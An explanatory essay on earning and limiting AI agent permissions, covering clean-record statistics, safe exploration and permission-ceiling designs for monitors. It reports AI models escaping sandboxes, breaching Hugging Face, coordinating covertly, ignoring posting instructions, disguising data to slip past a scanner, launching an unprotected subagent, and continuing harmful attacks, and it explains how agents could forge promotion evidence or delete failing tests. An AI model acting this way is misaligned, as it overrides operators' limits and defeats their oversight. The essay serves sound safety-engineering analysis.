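One good outcome is also weak evidence about what a model will do next time. Anthropic's research model originally decided to stop attacking, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the original transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs. Anthropic concluded that the original decision to stop may have been lucky.

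In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, an explanation similar to Amazon's for the Kiro outage. In September, after a longer investigation, it revised this view and said that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

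Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. If anything, the September findings strengthen the case for a connection test, since even a 30% rate is far too high for a company to rely on the model's judgment when a test environment turns out to be open.

### Many attempts and one breach

Limiting each action may not limit what a long series of actions can achieve. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the models had earlier used an internal message board to help each other with tasks without OpenAI's knowledge.

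An effort of this kind can succeed even if nearly every attempt fails. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a control, and a group of agents makes 5,000 independent attempts. On average, about 4,995 will fail, and the log will show the control working each time, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3%.

An operator can reduce this risk by limiting the number of refusals as well as checking each action. If the agents had to stop after 20 attempts in total, the chance that any attempt succeeded would fall to about 2%. The limit has to cover the whole group, because 250 agents with 20 attempts each could still make 5,000 attempts.

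### How OpenAI withdrew and restored a model's access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. The company gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored its use. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The public project it was working on had instructions to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then submitted its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

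A simple connection test might not have revealed this weakness. The sandbox was meant to block outside access, and it had contained earlier models because they gave up. That was weak evidence that it would contain a model that would search for an hour. Before giving a more persistent model the same access, an operator should have someone spend at least that long trying to get out of the sandbox.

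In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised what it was sending until the scanner no longer detected it. OpenAI concluded that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model instead of moving it down a tier. Its staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. They also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.

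OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says, without giving numbers, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only ones it judged low-severity. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so a replay without problems might have been due to chance.

The low-severity label is debatable in at least one case. The model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no harm, but the safeguards had missed it. In another case, the model started a second agent with its protections switched off, although the task didn't require it. ToolPrivBench measures this kind of unnecessary power.

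After these tests, OpenAI restored limited internal access and kept the monitor running. When OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. OpenAI didn't say how many sessions this covers. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

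The post doesn't say whether OpenAI fixed the sandbox weakness the model had found. The new monitor might catch another attempt to use it, but monitoring isn't a substitute for fixing it. An operator in the same position should repeat the exact action that got through, confirm that the sandbox now blocks it, and only then restore the model's access.

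## What a record of small successes can justify

OpenAI's model ran for weeks without a serious incident after its access was restored, but how reassuring that is depends on how many sessions it ran in that time. A system with no recorded failures can still have a failure rate above zero, and it takes a long record to establish that the rate is very low.

### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails each action independently with probability p, its chance of completing n actions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 20% of the time would complete 50 actions without a failure about once in 70,000 tries, so a clean record of that length practically rules out a failure rate of 20%. An agent that fails 2% of the time would do it in 36% of tries, so the same record doesn't rule out a 2% rate.

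Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. They reject any failure rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time, and the highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table applies each bound to a support agent that handles 20 tickets an hour for eight hours.

| Clean actions | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
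|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.3 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16 |

For long records the bound is close to 3/n, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many actions. One failure in 50 actions raises the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%, and the agent then needs 30 more successes in a row to bring it back down to 5.8%.

Whether 5.8% is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. The *Ajar* benchmark gives an irreversible action that moves money 27 times the weight of a harmless read. An operator who accepts a 5.8% bound for reads and wants the same weighted risk for payments needs a bound of about 0.2%, which takes roughly 1,390 payments without a failure.

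The formula also assumes that trials are independent and that every failure is noticed, and real work often breaks these assumptions. An outage can bring in dozens of near-identical complaints, and an agent that sorts one of them correctly will probably sort them all correctly. If 50 tickets came in five such batches of ten, they count as about five independent trials, and the bound rises from 5.8% to 45%. If the checks catch only half of the failures, 50 independent actions with no detected failures give a bound of 11.6%.

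The operator should fix the number of actions in advance. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of completing any particular 50 actions without a failure. But if the operator promotes it after any 50 successes in a row, the agent can keep trying, and it will reach that mark after about 240 actions on average. A rolling window like Amazon's 50 actions has the same weakness, because a mediocre agent that works long enough will have a lucky stretch.

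### From reads to a first deletion

The p in the formula is the failure rate for one kind of action. Suppose two agents each mishandle 0.1% of reads, but one would mishandle 0.1% of deletions and the other 40%. Their records after 3,000 reads will look alike, so an operator who has only those records can't tell the agents apart.

If an agent has no deletions on record, the upper bound on its failure rate for deletions is 100%. Counting different types of action together can obscure this. If an agent has completed 3,000 actions without a failure, 2,990 reads and ten writes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.1% for all actions together but 26% for writes alone.

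A good reading record should count as some evidence that an agent will delete the right tickets, since an agent that often misunderstands tickets will probably delete the wrong ones. To say how strong that evidence is, the operator needs an assumption about how failure rates for different actions are related, and can't get it from the record of reads. Research on safe exploration, which studies how to experiment without ever trying something harmful, makes an assumption of this kind explicit.

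### How SafeOpt widens a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm called SafeOpt. One application is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury. Physicians can place the electrodes in many configurations, and nobody knows beforehand which will help the patient and which will cause pain. The aim is to find a good configuration without trying any whose result falls below a safety threshold.

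SafeOpt needs at least one configuration that is already known to be safe. It also assumes smoothness, meaning that similar configurations have similar results. More exactly, there is a known number L, and moving a distance d from one configuration to another can change the result by at most L × d. After trying configuration x, SafeOpt treats a new configuration x′ as safe if

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

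where ℓ(x) is the low end of the estimate for x and h is the threshold. The algorithm uses the low end because measurements are noisy.

In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is 50, the first configuration scores at least 80, and L is 10 points per step. Any configuration within three steps of the first must score at least 80 − 30 = 50, so they are all safe to try. If a configuration three steps away turns out to score at least 70, the safe region extends two steps beyond it. If it scores exactly 50, the region stops growing in that direction.

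SafeOpt then chooses its next trial from the configurations that might be the best so far and those that might enlarge the safe region, picking the one with the most uncertain outcome. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that always tries the most promising configuration in the safe region. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it skipped poor but safe configurations near the threshold, and so gathered no evidence about what lay past them. An operator can make the same mistake by giving an agent a month of easy tickets, which add little evidence for a wider grant compared with difficult tickets at the edge of the present one.

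If the assumptions hold, SafeOpt stays above the threshold throughout and finds a nearly optimal configuration among those it can reach safely, both with a high probability that the user sets in advance. Sui and colleagues tested it on existing data, using ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people and muscle responses from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. A standard algorithm without the safety rule soon chose films or stimulations below the threshold. SafeOpt did so only very rarely in the film test, where the data may not fit the smoothness assumption perfectly.

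*GoSafe* (2021), a later paper on robot learning, points out that SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best option connected to the starting set. If a band of harmful configurations separates two safe regions, SafeOpt will stay in the region where it began, even if the other contains a better option.

### Steps between reading and deleting

Some limits on an agent's permissions do have a natural measure of distance. Raising the limit from 20 tickets an hour to 50 can multiply the harm from wrong priorities by at most 2.5, provided each wrong priority does about the same harm. This bound can serve as L, so the effect of raising the volume limit is fairly predictable.

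The difference between reading and deleting can't be measured on a scale, and even a small difference within one operation can cause a serious failure. A specific value in one field made an otherwise routine CrowdStrike rule crash Windows.

An operator can still split the jump into steps that each change one thing. The support agent's maximum permissions don't include deletion, so suppose a different agent removes spam tickets.

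| Step | What the earlier record covers | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lists tickets it would delete, and nothing happens to them | How it reads tickets | Which tickets it picks |
| The agent moves them to a bin from which staff can restore them | Which tickets it picks | Real calls, with side effects such as notifications |
| Software empties the bin after 30 days unless someone objects | The picks and the calls | A loss that nobody can undo |

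If staff check 300 listed tickets and agree with every choice, the upper bound on the rate of wrong choices is 1.0%. That bound applies to moving tickets to the bin only if the tickets come from the same mix and the agent chooses the same way once its choices have effects. Models may behave differently when they believe they are being tested, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the incidents Anthropic disclosed.

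The harm from a wrong choice jumps at the last step, even if the agent's error rate stays the same or changes only gradually. The 30-day delay helps because it gives staff a chance to catch an error while it is still easy to fix, whereas a longer record only makes the error less likely.

Deletion also breaks SafeOpt's assumption that trying one option leaves the others unchanged. After a painful stimulation ends, the next one starts from roughly the same place, but a deleted record is unavailable for all later decisions. Sui and colleagues mention earlier research that handled lasting changes by allowing only behaviour from which the system could recover. They note that this is harder, that a safe course of action may not exist, and that the earlier method had no guarantee of finding the best one.

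### A partner who gains by waiting

So far, the agent is assumed to fail at a fixed rate, but economists have also studied partners who choose when to fail. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) analyses two partners who don't know whether they can trust each other and who jointly decide how much is at stake. In the best outcomes, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time, and untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. Trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are at first.

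Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, develop a version with a manager and a worker. Each period the manager sets the stakes, and the worker either cooperates or betrays the manager. If the worker cooperates, both gain an amount that grows with the stakes, and the relationship continues. If the worker betrays, the worker gains a larger amount once, the manager loses something, and the relationship ends. The manager doesn't know how much the worker would gain from betrayal.

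A numerical example shows why the speed of promotion matters. Suppose cooperation pays the worker an amount equal to the stakes each period, and the worker values a payment next period at 90% of the same payment now. Cooperating forever at stakes of 10 is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. A worker who would gain 50 (five times the stakes) from betrayal has no reason to betray, but one who would gain 150 (15 times the stakes) will betray sooner or later.

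When the second worker betrays depends on next period's stakes:

- If the stakes stay at 10, cooperating once and then betraying is worth 10 + 0.9 × 150 = 145. Betraying now is worth 150, so the worker betrays now.
- If the stakes rise to 11, waiting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 165 = 158.5, so the worker waits.
- If the stakes double to 20, waiting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 300 = 280, and the worker has even more reason to wait.

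The turning point is an increase of about 3.7% per period. A worker who would gain more from betrayal needs a faster increase to keep waiting, but above about 11% per period, every such worker waits for as long as the increases continue. Patience matters even more, since an increase of 0.34% is enough for a worker who values next period's payment at 99% of the same payment now and would gain 150 times the stakes from betrayal.

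Small stakes expose an unreliable partner when they stay small for long enough that waiting for larger ones isn't worthwhile. When promotion is fast and predictable, reliable and unreliable partners would both produce a clean record. In Hua and Watson's solution, the stakes start low and rise gradually to their maximum. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people who could start small built trust.

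This is more complicated when managers can change their plans. Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) finds that only one way of starting small meets a strong condition on renegotiation, and Watson contrasts its outcome with the quick separation in the companion paper. An operator might plan three months at low stakes but shorten the period after a good first month, and an agent that expects this has a reason to behave well for that month.

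These models describe people and firms with stable aims, but an AI agent that misfiles tickets through incompetence isn't waiting for a chance to betray anyone. If the work is the same, its errors will show up as often at low stakes as at high ones, so a trial can measure its ability without any theory of betrayal. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) is a better comparison for this problem. It studies buyers who place a trial order with a firm in a developing country to learn whether the firm can carry out a large project.

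Waiting until the stakes are higher becomes a realistic concern when somebody else can influence the agent. An attacker could plant an instruction that takes effect only after the agent can issue refunds, or publish a useful skill and change it once many agents depend on it. A model that pursued its own aim across many tasks would raise the same concern. Keeping the stakes at the same level might expose an impatient attacker, but a patient one would keep waiting, so the operator has to limit what the agent could do when it stops cooperating.

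### A ceiling that good behaviour can't raise

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose such a limit for agents that change while they work. They accept that good performance can justify more authority, but they object to letting it raise the final limit. They argue that any system of earned authority needs "a bound that no performance can move".

Under their proposal, the user fixes the ceiling when granting authority to the agent. The authority in force at any moment, which they call active authority, starts somewhere at or below the ceiling. The agent or its host program can propose a change. A reduction takes effect without any evidence, and anything else needs whatever evidence the grant specifies. A program outside the agent, the monitor, then applies one rule:

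active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the elements that two sets have in common. Suppose a support agent's ceiling allows it to read tickets, set priorities, add notes and close tickets, but it can currently only read tickets and set priorities. After a good month, its host program proposes letting it read, set priorities, close and delete. The intersection of that proposal and the ceiling is reading, setting priorities and closing. Deletion is excluded no matter how long the agent's good record is, because only a new grant from the user can change the ceiling.

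The proof that the agent stays below the ceiling is one line long:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The first link assumes that a tool call never does more than the monitor predicts. The middle link holds because the monitor refuses any request outside active authority. The last link follows from the intersection rule, since the intersection of two sets contains only what is in both.

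With three further assumptions, the result extends to everything the agent does. Every protected effect must pass through the monitor (the 1975 principle of complete mediation). If the agent passes work to another agent, that agent's authority must also stay within a limit the user set. And the first agent must not be able to change the monitor.

Zhang and Zhang give an example of the first link breaking. A coding agent may edit source files and run tests, but it has no tool that can use the network. Someone adds a network service, and the host program reloads its settings without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the tests with their output directed to the new service. The monitor allows this because it looks like an ordinary test run, although it sends data out of the machine. The monitor will allow the next such run too, so the number of effects outside the ceiling has no limit.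 The operator could expose this particular gap with a probe, by running a test that tries to contact an outside address and checking whether anything arrives.

### Evidence the agent can produce itself

The proof doesn't depend on the evidence for promotion, so it holds even if all of that evidence is forged. False evidence can at most raise active authority to the ceiling. Operators can therefore use ordinary signals, such as test results and error rates, to decide how much authority to activate within the ceiling, even if an attacker could fake those signals.

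However, those signals can't support a stricter guarantee. A coding agent that earns promotion by passing tests may be able to delete the tests that fail. Zhang and Zhang show that if an agent can produce all the evidence it needs to reach the ceiling, their analysis can't certify any limit below it. Similarly, on a ladder of tiers, the analysis can guarantee only that the agent won't go above the highest tier its own conduct can reach, whatever tier it holds today.

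An agent can only produce evidence with the authority it has, so promotion may have to proceed in stages. Take a coding agent that starts with permission to edit files, under a ceiling that also includes running tests, pushing code to the shared repository and deploying it to customers:

1. Tidy edits earn it permission to run tests.
2. Passing tests earn it permission to push code.
3. Deployment requires a signature from a person whom the agent can't imitate.

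An attacker who controls the agent can get as far as pushing code, since each stage supplies the evidence for the next, but can't deploy it without the designated person's signature. The operator can therefore promise that no deployment will happen unless that person signs, which is a stricter guarantee than the ceiling.

Every path to the dangerous permission has to include the outside requirement. If the agent can earn permission to deploy through either a signature or 300 successful pushes, the signature adds nothing to the guarantee. Besides a signature, Zhang and Zhang suggest a certificate from an outside system, a test given by an evaluator that the agent doesn't control, or a waiting period.

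Checks on an agent can be less independent than they look. A manager who signs off after reading only the agent's own summary adds no independent evidence. Using a second model to grade the first can have the same problem. If two checkers each miss 10% of failures, both will miss about 1% when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% when the second is a copy of the first and misses the same failures. Zhang and Zhang leave open how independent such evidence is in practice and how much work it would create.

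Outside evidence seems worth the effort for the most dangerous permissions. It is harder to justify for each small change to less dangerous ones, where frequent requests would bring back the burden of approval prompts. For those changes, the agent's own record is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a security guarantee.

Authority based on a record also tends to grow, because past successes stay in the log. Zhang and Zhang recommend withdrawing permissions the agent hasn't used recently, much as leases expire in elastic least privilege. This reduces everyday exposure but not the worst case, because an agent that has earned a permission once can usually earn it again the same way.

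### When a record stops applying

The statistical bound assumes that the agent stays the same from the first action to the last. Zhang and Zhang handle changes with a second safeguard, separate from the ceiling. The grant lists the kinds of change under which it remains valid. If any other kind occurs, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the agent's permissions have not changed. Zhang and Zhang describe six kinds of change, which can overlap.

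| What changed | Example | Why the grant may no longer fit | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the agent | A new model, prompt or stored memory | Something different now chooses the actions | Test again, and continue only if the grant covers such a change |
| Capability | A new tool, credential or network connection | The agent may be able to cause new effects | Work out its active authority again |
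| Delegation | A new subagent | The user never assessed the agent now acting | Give the subagent only what its part of the task needs |
| Task phase | From testing code to pushing it | The next action has more serious consequences | Require a separate permission for the new phase |
| Trust in the inputs | Text from a web page becomes a stored instruction | Outsiders may influence later actions | Track where the text came from, and review high-impact actions |
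| Enforcement | A changed sandbox, log or approval rule | The protection behind the grant may be weaker | Block actions until someone outside the agent's control has approved the change |

The change of phase is the easiest to overlook. When a coding agent finishes testing and starts to push its work, its model, prompt and tools haven't changed, so a check only for new tools will miss the shift. But suspending the grant after any change would stop an agent that had only saved a harmless note. Zhang and Zhang have each grant specify which changes matter.

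Changing the model weakens a track record more than any other change. An agent that handles 160 tickets a day needs about 19 working days to collect 3,000 clean actions. If its developer replaces the model every two weeks, the operator can never justify claiming the 0.1% bound for the current version. Counting the old version's actions as well requires another smoothness assumption, that the two versions fail at similar rates. Running the new model on stored tickets and comparing its choices with the old model's would test that assumption faster than starting from zero, but only for tickets like the stored ones. Developers may also change a hosted model without announcing it, which Zhang and Zhang list as an unsolved problem.

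A record can become irrelevant even if nobody changes the agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, requires evidence to be valid and, separately, to apply to the present situation. Suppose an evaluator has tested a trading agent in calm markets, and then a crisis begins. The test results are still valid, but they come from a market unlike the current one. Shajari's system would reduce the agent's authority, for example by lowering its trading limits, requiring a person's approval, or letting it only make recommendations. The agent could regain authority once there was evidence that fit the current market, but never beyond a ceiling set by the person or organisation it works for.

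Shajari agrees with Zhang and Zhang on the ceiling but responds to change differently. Zhang and Zhang stop the grant when a change falls outside its terms, and somebody has to intervene. Shajari's system recalculates how much authority the remaining evidence supports, so the agent can sometimes continue with less authority. This interrupts work less often, but the system responds to a changed condition only if somebody has recorded which evidence depends on it.

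When an agent's authority is recalculated, the change also has to apply to work already in a queue. Shajari numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the system approves an order under version 41, and a market shock then reduces the trading limit and creates version 42, the program that submits orders should reject the old approval. The risk is similar to that of the stale reads in the support-ticket example, except that here the permission is out of date.

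The two designs also protect promotion evidence at different points. Shajari protects how the evidence is judged by barring the agent's planning software from rewriting policies, decisions about evidence or the record of the agent's authority. Zhang and Zhang require the evidence to come from outside the agent. An operator needs both protections, because an agent that can't alter a test's verdict may still be able to choose an easy test, and an independent tester is of little use if the agent can edit the result.

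Shajari tested a prototype on scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as designed, ignored changes that shouldn't have mattered, and rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. These tests show that the software follows its rules in one setting, but not that the rules would have prevented losses in a real market.

### Harm below the ceiling

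Zhang and Zhang's theorem covers only actions outside the permission ceiling. It doesn't establish that an action is correct or what the user wanted. A support agent with permission to close tickets could close every open ticket in its queue, and the theorem would still hold.

It also treats each effect separately, so an agent can read a confidential file and reveal its contents in a permitted message without exceeding the ceiling. Preventing that requires tracking where information goes, as Cordon does. Similarly, adding a software package and editing a settings file may each be permitted and harmless, but together they can open a route to the network. Zhang and Zhang call this the main open problem in their model. Their work is entirely formal, so nobody yet knows how often permissions remain in place after the conditions they were meant for have ended, or how often the model's rules would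 interrupt harmless work.

They also give no general method for choosing the ceiling. A high ceiling makes the guarantee nearly meaningless, while a low one keeps stopping the agent. One approach is to calculate the possible losses from ordinary errors and hostile control separately. Suppose a company considers letting the support agent issue up to 20 refunds a day, each of up to $50, after 300 supervised refunds without a mistake. The bound on the error rate is 1.0%, so if errors occur at random and the new refunds are like the earlier ones, the company should expect to lose no more than about $10 a day on average. If an attacker takes control of the agent, the 300 good refunds are irrelevant, and the company could lose up to $1,000 a day until someone notices. A longer record without mistakes would lower the $10 estimate, but only a lower ceiling or faster detection would limit the loss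 from an attack.
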